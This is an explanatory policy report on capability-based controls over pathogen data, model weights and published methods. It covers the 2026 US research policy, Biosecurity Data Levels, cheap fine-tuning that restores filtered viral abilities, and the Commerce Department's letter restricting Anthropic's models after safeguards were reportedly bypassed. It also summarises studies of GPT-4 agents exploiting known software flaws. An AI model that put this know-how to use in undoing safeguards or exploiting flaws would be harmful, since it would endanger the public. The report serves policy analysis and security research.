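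The policy has replaced the 2024 rules, but the system for applying it is unfinished. In its notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH (2026) told institutions that flagged projects would stay paused until the review body and the agencies' guidance both existed. Counting from July 20, the review body is due on October 18 and the guidance on November 17. (The policy's opening section gives agencies until January for the guidance, but NIH is working to the earlier deadline.)

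Scientists disagree about whether dropping the list was wise. Wain-Hobson, a virologist and longtime critic of gain-of-function research, welcomes the change in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, arguing that no number of lists can cover everything biology might produce. Wain-Hobson reads the ban as covering the experiments that adapted H5N1 bird flu.

Others think the new wording is too vague. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the dispute, says that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has called for tighter regulation, warned that the policy could be either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist, said that it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. ASPR, by contrast, presents the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones.

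When the 2024 policy drew part of its Category 1 list from a risk group, it expressly left out the tuberculosis bacterium. Without the list, researchers whose organism used to be exempt must make a case for each experiment. According to Huxiu, about half of the 40 projects that the government paused in 2025 involve tuberculosis, and critics point out that the disease spreads slowly and is treatable. The review body may still clear many of these projects.

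Institutions and lead scientists also have a strong reason to be cautious, because they can lose federal funding and be barred from new life-science funds for up to five years if they fail to recognise and report that a project has unexpectedly become dangerous gain-of-function research. The policy therefore penalises them for missing a danger as well as for hiding one, while leaving much of the definition of danger to their judgment.

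Companies that make DNA to order face a similar change. Ram (2026) explains in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that from October 13 a federal standard requires them to identify dangerous sequences by what they do rather than by their resemblance to a listed sequence. The promised guidance had still not appeared on October 2.

### Biosecurity Data Levels

Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) extend capability-based control from experiments to datasets. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) sorts pathogen data into five levels according to what an AI model could learn from them. An overlapping group published the proposal in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black et al., 2026). The levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated.

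| Level | What a model could learn | Typical data | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Most biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus | Genome and protein sequences, protein structures | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Sequences labelled with their effects, laboratory measurements | Accredited users, hardware keys, watermarked data |
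| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Similar labelled data and measurements, results from animal studies | Approval of each use, work in a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants from likely pandemic families come to exceed known natural viruses in transmissibility, virulence or immune evasion | Data on variants with demonstrated enhancements | Screening in advance, with the strictest monitoring |

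File type does not affect a dataset's level in this scheme. Two text files of genetic sequences from the same human virus could look almost identical, but one would belong at BDL-1 because it contains only sequences, and the other at BDL-3 because it also records what particular changes do. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that this second kind of information, called functional data, is especially important. They argue that bodies and cells are too complicated for a model to predict reliably how a virus will behave from its genome alone.

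For the upper levels, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes trusted research environments, where approved scientists bring their code to the data instead of downloading a copy. Staff check the results before anything leaves. The environment should also block the export of weights from any model trained there on high-hazard data, since the weights could contain much of what the model learned from that data. Health researchers already use such environments for patient records, but not for large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

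The lower levels depend mainly on knowing who the users are, which may be a weakness. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a report in which the AI company Anthropic said that state-linked groups doing dual-use research routinely evaded its access controls. These groups would probably be no easier to exclude from a biological data archive.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so sequences that are already public would stay public, and it leaves the vast majority of biological data at BDL-0. Restrictions would lapse for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the early days of that pandemic. The outbreak exemption partly addresses the concern that controls could slow a response, but somebody would first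 have to recognise that an outbreak was significant, and scientists most urgently want to share data while that is still uncertain.

### What models lose when developers leave data out

The levels make sense only if withholding data limits what a model can do. Bloomfield and colleagues cite two models, ESM3 for proteins and Evo 2 for genomes, that performed poorly on certain tasks involving viruses after their developers left viral data out of training.

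Maiwald and colleagues tested the effect more systematically. They trained protein models based on the existing ESM-2 design, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Some were trained on the full dataset, and others on versions with one of four sets of viral proteins removed. Each model trained on roughly 315 billion tokens, the units that make up a sequence.

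One test compared the models' rankings of mutations by their effect on a protein with laboratory measurements. A score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. At 3 billion parameters, removing all proteins labelled as viral lowered the average score across 31 viral datasets by 0.124. For the three smallest models, the change was not statistically significant.

Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models because their unfiltered versions performed better to begin with. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered models gained 0.196 on viral proteins and the filtered models gained 0.071, about 36% as much (with a wide margin of error, 13% to 60%). On non-viral proteins, the filtered models kept 99% of the gain. Filtering can therefore weaken a model in one area while leaving it useful elsewhere, which is what a capability-based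 rule requires.

But most of the loss was on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The largest model's score dropped by 0.342 across six retrovirus datasets, but by only 0.018 across nine datasets from the influenza family. In a separate test of predicting hidden parts of protein sequences, most of the effect was on human-infecting viruses that the researchers had not classed as pathogens of concern.

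This seems to be partly because the unfiltered models predicted retrovirus sequences best. Filtering can only remove an ability that the model would otherwise have acquired. This filter would have achieved very little on the mutation test for a regulator worried about pandemic influenza.

These tests are also proxies, because Maiwald and colleagues measured a change in prediction rather than a change in anyone's chance of causing a pandemic. Ranking mutations correctly might help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person would still need to make the virus, and it would have to work.

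### Whether fine-tuning restores the ability

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed, and checked when each performed as well as the unfiltered model of the same size.

Performance on viral proteins recovered at every model size. The most expensive case was sequence prediction in the largest model, which took an estimated 12 to 20 hours on one H100, a processor common in AI data centres, or 47 to 79 dollars at 4 dollars an hour. Recovering the ability to rank mutations took about a third as much computation. The process slightly reduced performance on non-viral proteins, but by far less than it improved performance on viral ones.

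Earlier evidence supported the same conclusion, but less strongly. Some of the researchers behind the BDL proposal had fine-tuned Evo 2 on human-infecting viruses, after which it was better at predicting sequences from such viruses and identifying variants of the COVID-19 virus that escape immunity. But Maiwald and colleagues point out that nobody had an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so the study could not show how much of the ability lost to filtering had returned.

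Language models show a similar pattern. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed dual-use biology from the training text of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Maiwald and colleagues report that reversing this took up to 10,000 fine-tuning steps, orders of magnitude more computation than undoing safeguards added after the main training. They estimate that it would still cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

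That proviso is the best argument for controlling data. If a few dozen dollars of computing can undo a filter, the main obstacle left is getting hold of the data. Bloomfield and colleagues make this point themselves, arguing that developers could release models more openly if the data needed to reverse their safeguards were under control. (Maiwald and another author of the filtering study also worked on the BDL proposal, though the unfavourable result for filtering makes it hard to accuse them of steering the evidence.)

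The proposal would not have prevented this recovery, because the fine-tuning used sequences from an existing database and the BDL rules would cover only new data. The rules could make more difference for functional data that nobody has collected yet, which are expensive to produce. But the filtering study removed only sequences, so it did not test whether functional data matter as much as the upper levels imply.

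### Predicting a capability before anyone can measure it

A capability-based rule has to take effect before publication, when nobody has yet seen what people will do with the artifact. This is particularly difficult for a dataset, because measuring what a model learns from it requires training models with and without it, as Maiwald and colleagues did. But under the BDL proposal, scientists would classify their data before collecting them. The correct classification may also change when a better model appears.

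Bloomfield and colleagues accept much of this objection. They call their levels hypotheses and ask for more experiments that include or exclude particular kinds of data. They note that several models already predict the fitness of viruses from sequences alone. They say the levels will need revision if models can generalise that well without functional data.

They propose taking most of the prediction away from individual scientists. They criticise the DURC policies for asking researchers what is "reasonably anticipated" to happen, and want rules that leave little room for local judgment. Their definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase, but they intend these only as a starting point. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the definitions into specific instructions, naming virus families, types of data and quantities. Scientists would make a first classification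 with a simple tool, committees would review it by a guaranteed deadline, and anyone who disagreed could appeal. The rules would bind private laboratories as well as those with federal grants.

This would be fairer to researchers than the 2026 policy, which leaves them to make the first prediction and can punish them if they are wrong. But an instruction that names virus families and quantities of data is again a list of proxies, chosen for their expected link to capability and open to correction. How well that works depends on whether someone runs the experiments. A board that relied on expectation alone might well have put influenza and retrovirus sequences at the same level, and on the mutation test it would have been right about only one of them.

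## Model weights and the US export controls of 2025 and 2026

The file type of a model's weights does not indicate what the model can do. The filtered and unfiltered protein models had the same format and size, and a harmless chatbot may come in the same type of file as a model that can break into computer networks.

Weights are still more sensible to single out than most file types, because they hold the result of the most expensive step in making a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that anyone who has them can alter the model or get round its safeguards at little cost, and that the developer can never recall them. But Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, and even among the ten most downloaded, some were about 400 times larger than others. A rule about weights therefore needs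 a second criterion to pick out the dangerous ones. Since 2024, US officials have considered using measured risk as this criterion, adopted training compute, and then simply named two models.

### The 2024 advice to monitor open weights

In 2024 NTIA, the Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications and information policy, recommended that the government monitor open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, rather than restrict them. NTIA considered their marginal risk, which is the risk they add to what closed models and other tools already pose. It found too little evidence about this risk to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future.

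Under its plan, officials would collect evidence about what models could do, compare it with thresholds set beforehand for each kind of risk, and intervene if a model crossed one. They might limit the sharing of weights, require a licence before release, or leave the weights unrestricted and control something else, such as the physical materials needed to build a dangerous object that a model had helped to design.

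Timing mattered because nobody can remove a capability from circulation once an open model has it. NTIA wanted the government to treat closed models as an early warning and to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a closed model gaining a capability and an open one matching it. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models took about 5 to 22 months to catch up, depending on the task.

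NTIA accepted training compute and parameter counts as a first filter but expected any threshold based on them to go out of date. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had described dual-use models as having "tens of billions of parameters". Within months Meta released a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters.

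The plan depended on thresholds that nobody had written yet, and NTIA conceded that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of the risks. BIS, another Commerce Department agency, used a numerical threshold in its January 2025 rule on weights.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule covered exports of advanced chips, but it also added model weights to the Commerce Department's control list for the first time, as entry 4E091. The entry applied to models whose training took at least 10^26 computational operations.

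The rule required a licence to send covered weights to any other country, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text in an archive of AI laws. BIS would presume against granting a licence unless the recipient had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, such as Japan and Germany. Companies from those places could use an exception if they stored the weights securely. They also did not need a licence to share the weights with their permanent foreign employees. Otherwise, letting a foreign engineer in California handle the weights could have counted as a "deemed export" to the engineer's home country.

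Two exemptions narrowed the control further. It did not apply to weights that the developer had published, and it did not apply to closed models weaker than the best published one. BIS expressed the second exemption in terms of compute. If C is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published model, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks, then the threshold in practice was

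max(10^26, C).

If the best open model had been trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would have been exempt from the control, even though it exceeded the original threshold. This exemption roughly accounted for uplift, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one.

The allowance had weaknesses. Widely used benchmarks mostly measure general ability, so a closed model could have been average overall but much better than any open model at attacking networks. The adjustment could also only raise the threshold, so the weights of a very capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations would have stayed outside the rule however dangerous they were.

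Because the rule exempted published weights, a developer who wanted to share covered weights with one trusted laboratory in Brazil would have needed a licence that BIS presumed it would refuse, but could have posted the same file publicly without one. BIS had some reason for the exemption, because the export regulations already exclude most published information, with exceptions such as files for making guns. The exemption also makes sense if the aim was to stop rival countries from obtaining models that American companies were keeping secret, but it makes very little sense as a way to prevent misuse.

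BIS mostly did not restrict remote use of models. The rule's conditions for approved overseas data centres allowed them to offer access to models through an API, which lets other people's programs send requests to a model. BIS would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. A customer who could not obtain the weights could therefore still use the model.

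Entry 4E091 covered only a model's parameters, so it did not control training recipes either. BIS evidently knew these recipes were valuable, since it required approved data centres to guard "proprietary techniques used for advanced AI training" as closely as weights. But a researcher would not have needed a licence under this entry to publish such a technique, even if it let a foreign laboratory train an equivalent model.

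### In force but not enforced

Companies were due to start complying with the rule on May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. Commerce wrote that it had "announced" a rescission in the web version of the release and that it had "initiated" one in the PDF. It had not carried out the formal procedure required to repeal the rule.

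Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether Commerce's announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule was itself a rule. If so, the Congressional Review Act required Commerce to submit it to Congress before it took effect. Commerce replied that it was only explaining how it would use its discretion over enforcement. GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (May 12, 2026). It considered the announcement a rule because Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule against anybody, which in practice suspended licence requirements for a whole industry. The planned repeal was not yet final enough to review, and the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until it was repealed.

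The decision did not restart enforcement, but it left exporters uncertain. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised them to keep checking transactions against the rule because it was still legally in effect and the government has five years to bring a case, although companies could argue that they had relied on the press release. BIS removed the uncertainty on November 19, 2026, with a new rule that, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), formally rescinded the old one and deleted entry 4E091. The first US control on model weights had been legally in effect for 22 months, but BIS never enforced it.

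### The letter of June 12

On June 12, 2026, while that control was still in the regulations, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick separately sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export of its AI models Claude Fable 5, which was on general release, and Claude Mythos 5, which was more capable. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it cut off every user because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

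Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS require a particular company to get a licence for something the general rules don't restrict. BIS does not publish these letters or ask for comments first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has regularly used them for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, often before it announces a wider restriction. Lutnick's letter applied to everyone who was not American or a lawful US resident.

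The concern was about capability. A US company had told officials that researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and reach its cybersecurity abilities. Law professor Rozenshtein (2026) reports in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, compared the result to a working cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and that other public models could find them too.

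The disagreement is largely about uplift. Sacks described what Fable 5 could do, while Anthropic said it added little to models already on the market. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the danger, but the government published no evidence that anyone could use to check its claim. Commerce also didn't say how much uplift would be too much.

The letter gave other developers even less guidance. A laboratory can check a list of dangerous pathogens, but developers could not tell from a letter naming two of a competitor's products whether the next model would be restricted. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers. That claim is hard to assess because nobody outside the government knew what the standard was.

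The Congressional Review Act exempts rules addressed to a single identified company, which probably includes a letter like this one to Anthropic. If so, Commerce did not have to notify Congress of the restriction, although GAO said the non-enforcement policy, which lifted a control from a whole industry, did require notice.

### Whether access to a model is an export

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might have been trying to control: the weights, the dangerous answers a model can produce, and any access to the running model.

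Model weights fit export law best because they are a file that someone can send abroad. But Anthropic's weights stay on its servers when customers use a model through the API, so a control on weights alone would mainly have affected the foreign employees who handle them, including some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards.

The letter went further and treated access as an export. Mayer Brown calls this new in two respects. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. BIS had also told companies, in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests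 that BIS did not already have it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the rule on deemed exports, which covers the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access does not count as a release. A person who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer but never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

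Commerce could respond that customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on many of its answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the regulations already exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to something like the source code. The comparison is good but perhaps not decisive, because the essay also notes that Anthropic has often accused foreign laboratories of distilling its models. If distillation is that common, it is a more practical route than reverse engineering.

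The legal grounds Lutnick cited did not fit well either. One was a power to control exports that might reach military-intelligence users in listed countries such as China and Russia, but the letter also applied to a Canadian programmer. Another was a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The regulations define "technology" as information required to develop, produce or use an item, and the letter named no item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was required.

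Controlling model outputs would have come closest to a capability-based rule. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law already covers some outputs, because it restricts certain technical information whether a person or a machine wrote it. In tests by the Law Reform Institute, models from four leading US developers each produced information about at least one category of weapons-related item that would probably need an export licence. The testers did not build anything to check whether the information was correct.

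But such a rule would be very hard to follow. Classifying one technical document can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality, which users can misstate. A developer would have to make that judgment for every answer, immediately and for people it doesn't know. This difficulty is probably part of the appeal of restricting the whole model, but a model also does many things that no government wants to stop.

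Some critics doubted that export controls can work on software at all. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls need physical chokepoints, as when inspectors track machines by serial number. The argument is strong for weights that people have already downloaded, but weaker here, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint, and by midnight on June 12 nobody could use either model.

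### Exemption, lawsuit and withdrawal

On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence and restored access for Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said the partners were US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. This was managed access, with the government approving the list of partners. The letter did not restore access to Fable 5, so for a few days vetted users could use Mythos 5, the more capable model, while the public model stayed offline.

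Three days before that letter, a customer called Legion had sued the US government. Legion is a US company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadian developers who work from Canada. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential".

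No court ruled on that argument. Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* says that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Legion dropped its suit (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). It therefore remains unsettled whether access to a model is an export, and Commerce could send another developer a similar letter.

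Mayer Brown suggested a more orderly alternative. Once BIS knew which technical features worried it, it could publish a control in 0Y521, a holding category on its list for newly restricted items, so that developers would at least know the threshold. The November rule set a similar threshold for chips, though model developers still appear to have none. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a stated amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other places. Because the rule restricts remote use by controlling the chips, which are undoubtedly exports, BIS did not have to claim that renting out a computer is an export.

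### Tying release to tested risk

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system for open weights, in which the degree of openness depends on a risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A developer could release weights openly only with credible evidence that people could manage the risks, and would otherwise restrict access or withhold the weights. They complain that one company can now freely publish, after hardly any evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous.

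Özcan and colleagues, like NTIA, would judge models by test results, but the two disagree about what to do when the results are inconclusive. NTIA wanted evidence of risk before the government restricted anything, partly because a ban would prevent researchers from gathering that evidence. Özcan and colleagues want evidence of safety before release, because weights cannot be recalled and the lack of a catastrophe so far proves little. For most models NTIA's default seems better, since demonstrating safety is expensive and the danger is small. The argument for requiring evidence of safety first is strongest where a mistake could cause extreme harm, for instance with a model that might help someone make a pathogen.

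The tests would also have to assess the model that an attacker could make from the weights. Özcan and colleagues note that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that standard evaluations often miss the change. The protein study suggests that a deliberate attempt may require few resources. If a developer tested only the version it planned to post, a reassuring result could be out of date within days.

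Like NTIA's plan, the proposal requires someone to choose the thresholds, and it gives that job to AI safety institutes and other experts. The US government has moved towards staged release without publishing any thresholds. An executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary process for developers to work with officials before releasing a powerful model. Later that month OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, showed the government its next models and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of approved partners. In *License to model* (2026), HSF Kramer asks how voluntary this process can be after what happened to Anthropic.

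Staged release works best for a hosted model, because the developer can widen access gradually and stop if something goes wrong. Once the public has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can no longer control who has them. Even if the developer never releases the weights, staged release controls access only to its own model, and another laboratory may be able to train a similar one from the methods the developer has published.

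## Recipes: when a written method is as good as the code

A rule that withholds code but allows text achieves little if readers can rebuild the code from the text. The argument that they can has three premises:

1. The hardest part of most research is finding out which choices work, and a recipe records those choices.
2. Turning a recipe into code is routine work for a competent programmer.
3. AI coding systems make that work cheaper, and let people do it who could not program before.

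If all three are true, a group that publishes its recipe but withholds its code has disclosed most of what matters and delayed its readers only slightly. In the software-repair example, the ban on ready-to-run code would protect a program that an attacker could write from the published paper, recipe and tool schema.

A written method is not always as good as the code. Authors may leave out choices that matter, sometimes without noticing that they made them, and turning the description into working code may take more than programming. Readers also need whatever else the method calls for, such as weights, data or a laboratory.

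### What a recipe conveys

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, distinguishes six ways in which true information can create a risk. Four are useful for comparing recipes with code:

- **Data hazard:** specific details are dangerous, as with the blueprint of a weapon.
- **Idea hazard:** a general idea is dangerous even without the details, because a capable reader can work them out. Sometimes it is enough to show that something is possible.
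- **Attention hazard:** the ideas are already public, but someone points out which of them is worth pursuing.
- **Template hazard:** people can imitate an example, such as the way a successful firm organises its work, without anyone explaining it to them.

(The other two concern what a message reveals about its sender and the psychological effect of vivid presentation, which matter less here.)

A good recipe gives the reader data, such as settings and quantities, explains the idea, and shows which of many plausible approaches worked. Code usually contains more complete data, because a program needs a value for every setting, including any left out of the recipe by mistake. Code is also a template that readers can copy without understanding it. Withholding the code therefore removes the template and some of the data, but readers still have the idea and know which approach worked.

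Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts at secrecy often backfire, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. A group that announces a result but conspicuously withholds the code takes the same risk.

### GPT-2 and its replications

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others or automate abusive posts. It released the rest in stages over nine months, ending with the full 1.5-billion-parameter model (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, 2019).

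OpenAI withheld the larger weights but had already described the model, and students at two universities replicated it independently. One student, at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to publish the result after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that replication was feasible, three months before OpenAI released its own. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because "motivated actors" could replicate the results whatever OpenAI decided.

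They still thought the staged release had some effect on people with little or moderate skill. They monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse who showed limited technical understanding and no sign of being able to carry it out. They attributed this interest to media coverage of the launch. OpenAI's decision to withhold the model probably caused some of that coverage, in which case the precaution created an attention hazard.

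*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the staged release was controversial, though some researchers still recommended the approach. It's hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm, since OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse even after the larger models came out. But the replications show that even when a small group of students had read the description, withholding the weights delayed them by about six months.

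### Known software flaws, with and without a description

When somebody finds a flaw in widely used software, a short description usually goes into a public database called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The descriptions help users decide what to repair, and many don't explain how to attack the flaw. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) measured how much these descriptions helped an AI agent exploit the flaws.

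Researchers collected 15 known flaws, nearly all from a vulnerability database, and rebuilt the vulnerable systems in isolation. Their agent used GPT-4, then one of the strongest models available, and had five attempts at each flaw. When given descriptions of the flaws, it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) at least once, and 40% of its attempts succeeded. Without the descriptions, it exploited only one (7%).

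With a few sentences of public text, an agent that had nearly always failed often succeeded. Fang and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But without the descriptions, the agent still identified the right flaw in five cases and exploited only one of those. The text may therefore have helped with the attack as well as the search, though five cases are too few to be sure.

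The program that ran the agent was 91 lines long and used an existing public framework. The group in the software-repair example would be withholding a similar kind of program. Judging by this experiment, an attacker could probably write a basic version quickly, though a good one would take longer.

The text was useless without a capable model. GPT-3.5 and eight open models had the same descriptions but exploited none of the flaws, and two standard vulnerability scanners also failed. All these models are now well out of date, so the success rates are only of historical interest.

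Agents in later experiments depended less on the description. The best agents in *CVE-Bench* (2025) exploited 25% of its flaws with a description and 13% without one. This gap is much narrower than the earlier one, although the flaws and agents were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that a follow-up to the GPT-4 study used teams of agents to exploit flaws that nobody had publicly described.

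This complicates the third premise. Better AI systems make it easier to turn a written description into working code, but they can also work out more of its content themselves, so the description may provide less uplift.

### Rebuilding results from papers

OpenAI later tested the second premise more directly. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents 20 papers from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and asked them to reproduce the results from scratch. Each agent received a paper, clarifications from its authors and a file of instructions. All of this was text, so a rule against executable files would not have blocked it.

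The agents had up to 12 hours to write a program that reproduced the experiments. They could search the internet but not use the authors' code, and the researchers gave a score of zero to the 10 of 646 runs that used forbidden sources. The researchers ran each program on a fresh machine, and another AI model graded it against a detailed checklist drawn up with one of the paper's authors. The score is the weighted share of the checklist's requirements that the program met.

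In the main test, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and scored 21.0%. Starace and colleagues also tested people who had, or were working towards, a doctorate in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours, against 26.6% for an agent based on OpenAI's o1 model. The agent was ahead at first but made little progress after the first hour.

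If trained specialists meet fewer than half the requirements in 48 hours, even with help from the authors, turning a written method into code is not routine. But the benchmark demands more than misuse requires, because an agent loses marks for every experiment it fails to repeat, while someone misusing a method only needs it to work. Even the authors' own code would not have scored 100%, because it was often incomplete or contained bugs.

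Papers also tend to be less complete than recipes. PaperBench's researchers needed clarifications from the papers' authors that a stranger wouldn't have had, because the published text left too much unspecified. So PaperBench is better evidence about publishing an ordinary paper than about publishing a full recipe.

The agents did better at writing code than at getting it to work. The model o1 scored 43.4% on a cheaper version of the benchmark, in which the grader only checks whether the code looks correct, without running it. The later study *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses a small selection of papers from this version because the full evaluation is slow and expensive. A high score on this version would not establish that an agent can reproduce a result.

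The original PaperBench scores date from April 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do with a paper.

### Reasoning models built from incomplete recipes

Reasoning models write out a long chain of working before they answer, and replications of them provide evidence about complete and incomplete recipes. OpenAI popularised the approach with o1 but published neither the weights nor the method. In early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched o1's performance with R1. It released R1's weights, named the training algorithm and described the reward system, but withheld the training data and many of the settings.

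Others soon filled the gaps. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, reviewed the replications and found that several had reached comparable performance. DeepSeek had also trained smaller models on 800,000 private examples, and one of these scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition. A project called Light-R1 scored 73.0% with fewer than 80,000 examples, which it published. (The competition has only 30 problems, so small differences mean little. Few of the projects reported checking whether test questions had got into their training data.)

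Most of these projects had more than a recipe, because they used R1 itself to generate the worked solutions in their training data. Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong used no such solutions in *DAPO* (2025). They started from the same public model as one of DeepSeek's experiments and applied the algorithm DeepSeek had named.

For each question, this algorithm has the model write a group of answers and gives each one a reward *r*, which is high if the answer is correct. It then calculates how much better each answer is than the rest of its group:

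A = (r − group average) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. The first attempt scored 30 on the AIME, well below DeepSeek's 47. The researchers then added a series of changes, and the score rose with each one:

| Change, added to those above it | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's published algorithm alone | 30 |
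| Ignore answers that hit the length limit | 36 |
| Let unlikely tokens become more likely faster | 38 |
| Penalise answers gradually as they near the limit | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight, so that long answers count for more | 42 |
| Drop questions the model gets always right or always wrong | 50 |

The last change added eight points in this sequence, and a competent programmer could implement it from this short paragraph. If every answer to a question is right, each answer's score equals the group average, so A is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from the question. The change drops such questions, along with those the model always gets wrong.

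These results support the first premise. The choices missing from DeepSeek's account were worth about 20 points, far more than any particular piece of code. But leaving them out had a limited effect, because a well-equipped team recovered enough of them within about two months to beat DeepSeek's result. *DAPO* then published all of its changes, along with its code and data, so nobody else has to rediscover those changes.

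In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler recipe. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and selected 1,000 that were well written, difficult and varied. They used a Google model to generate worked solutions, then fine-tuned a public model from the Qwen family on these examples. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 processors, which would cost about 28 dollars at the price Maiwald and colleagues assumed for their protein models, 4 dollars per processor-hour. When the fine-tuned model began to end its reasoning too early, they added the word "Wait" so that it would continue.

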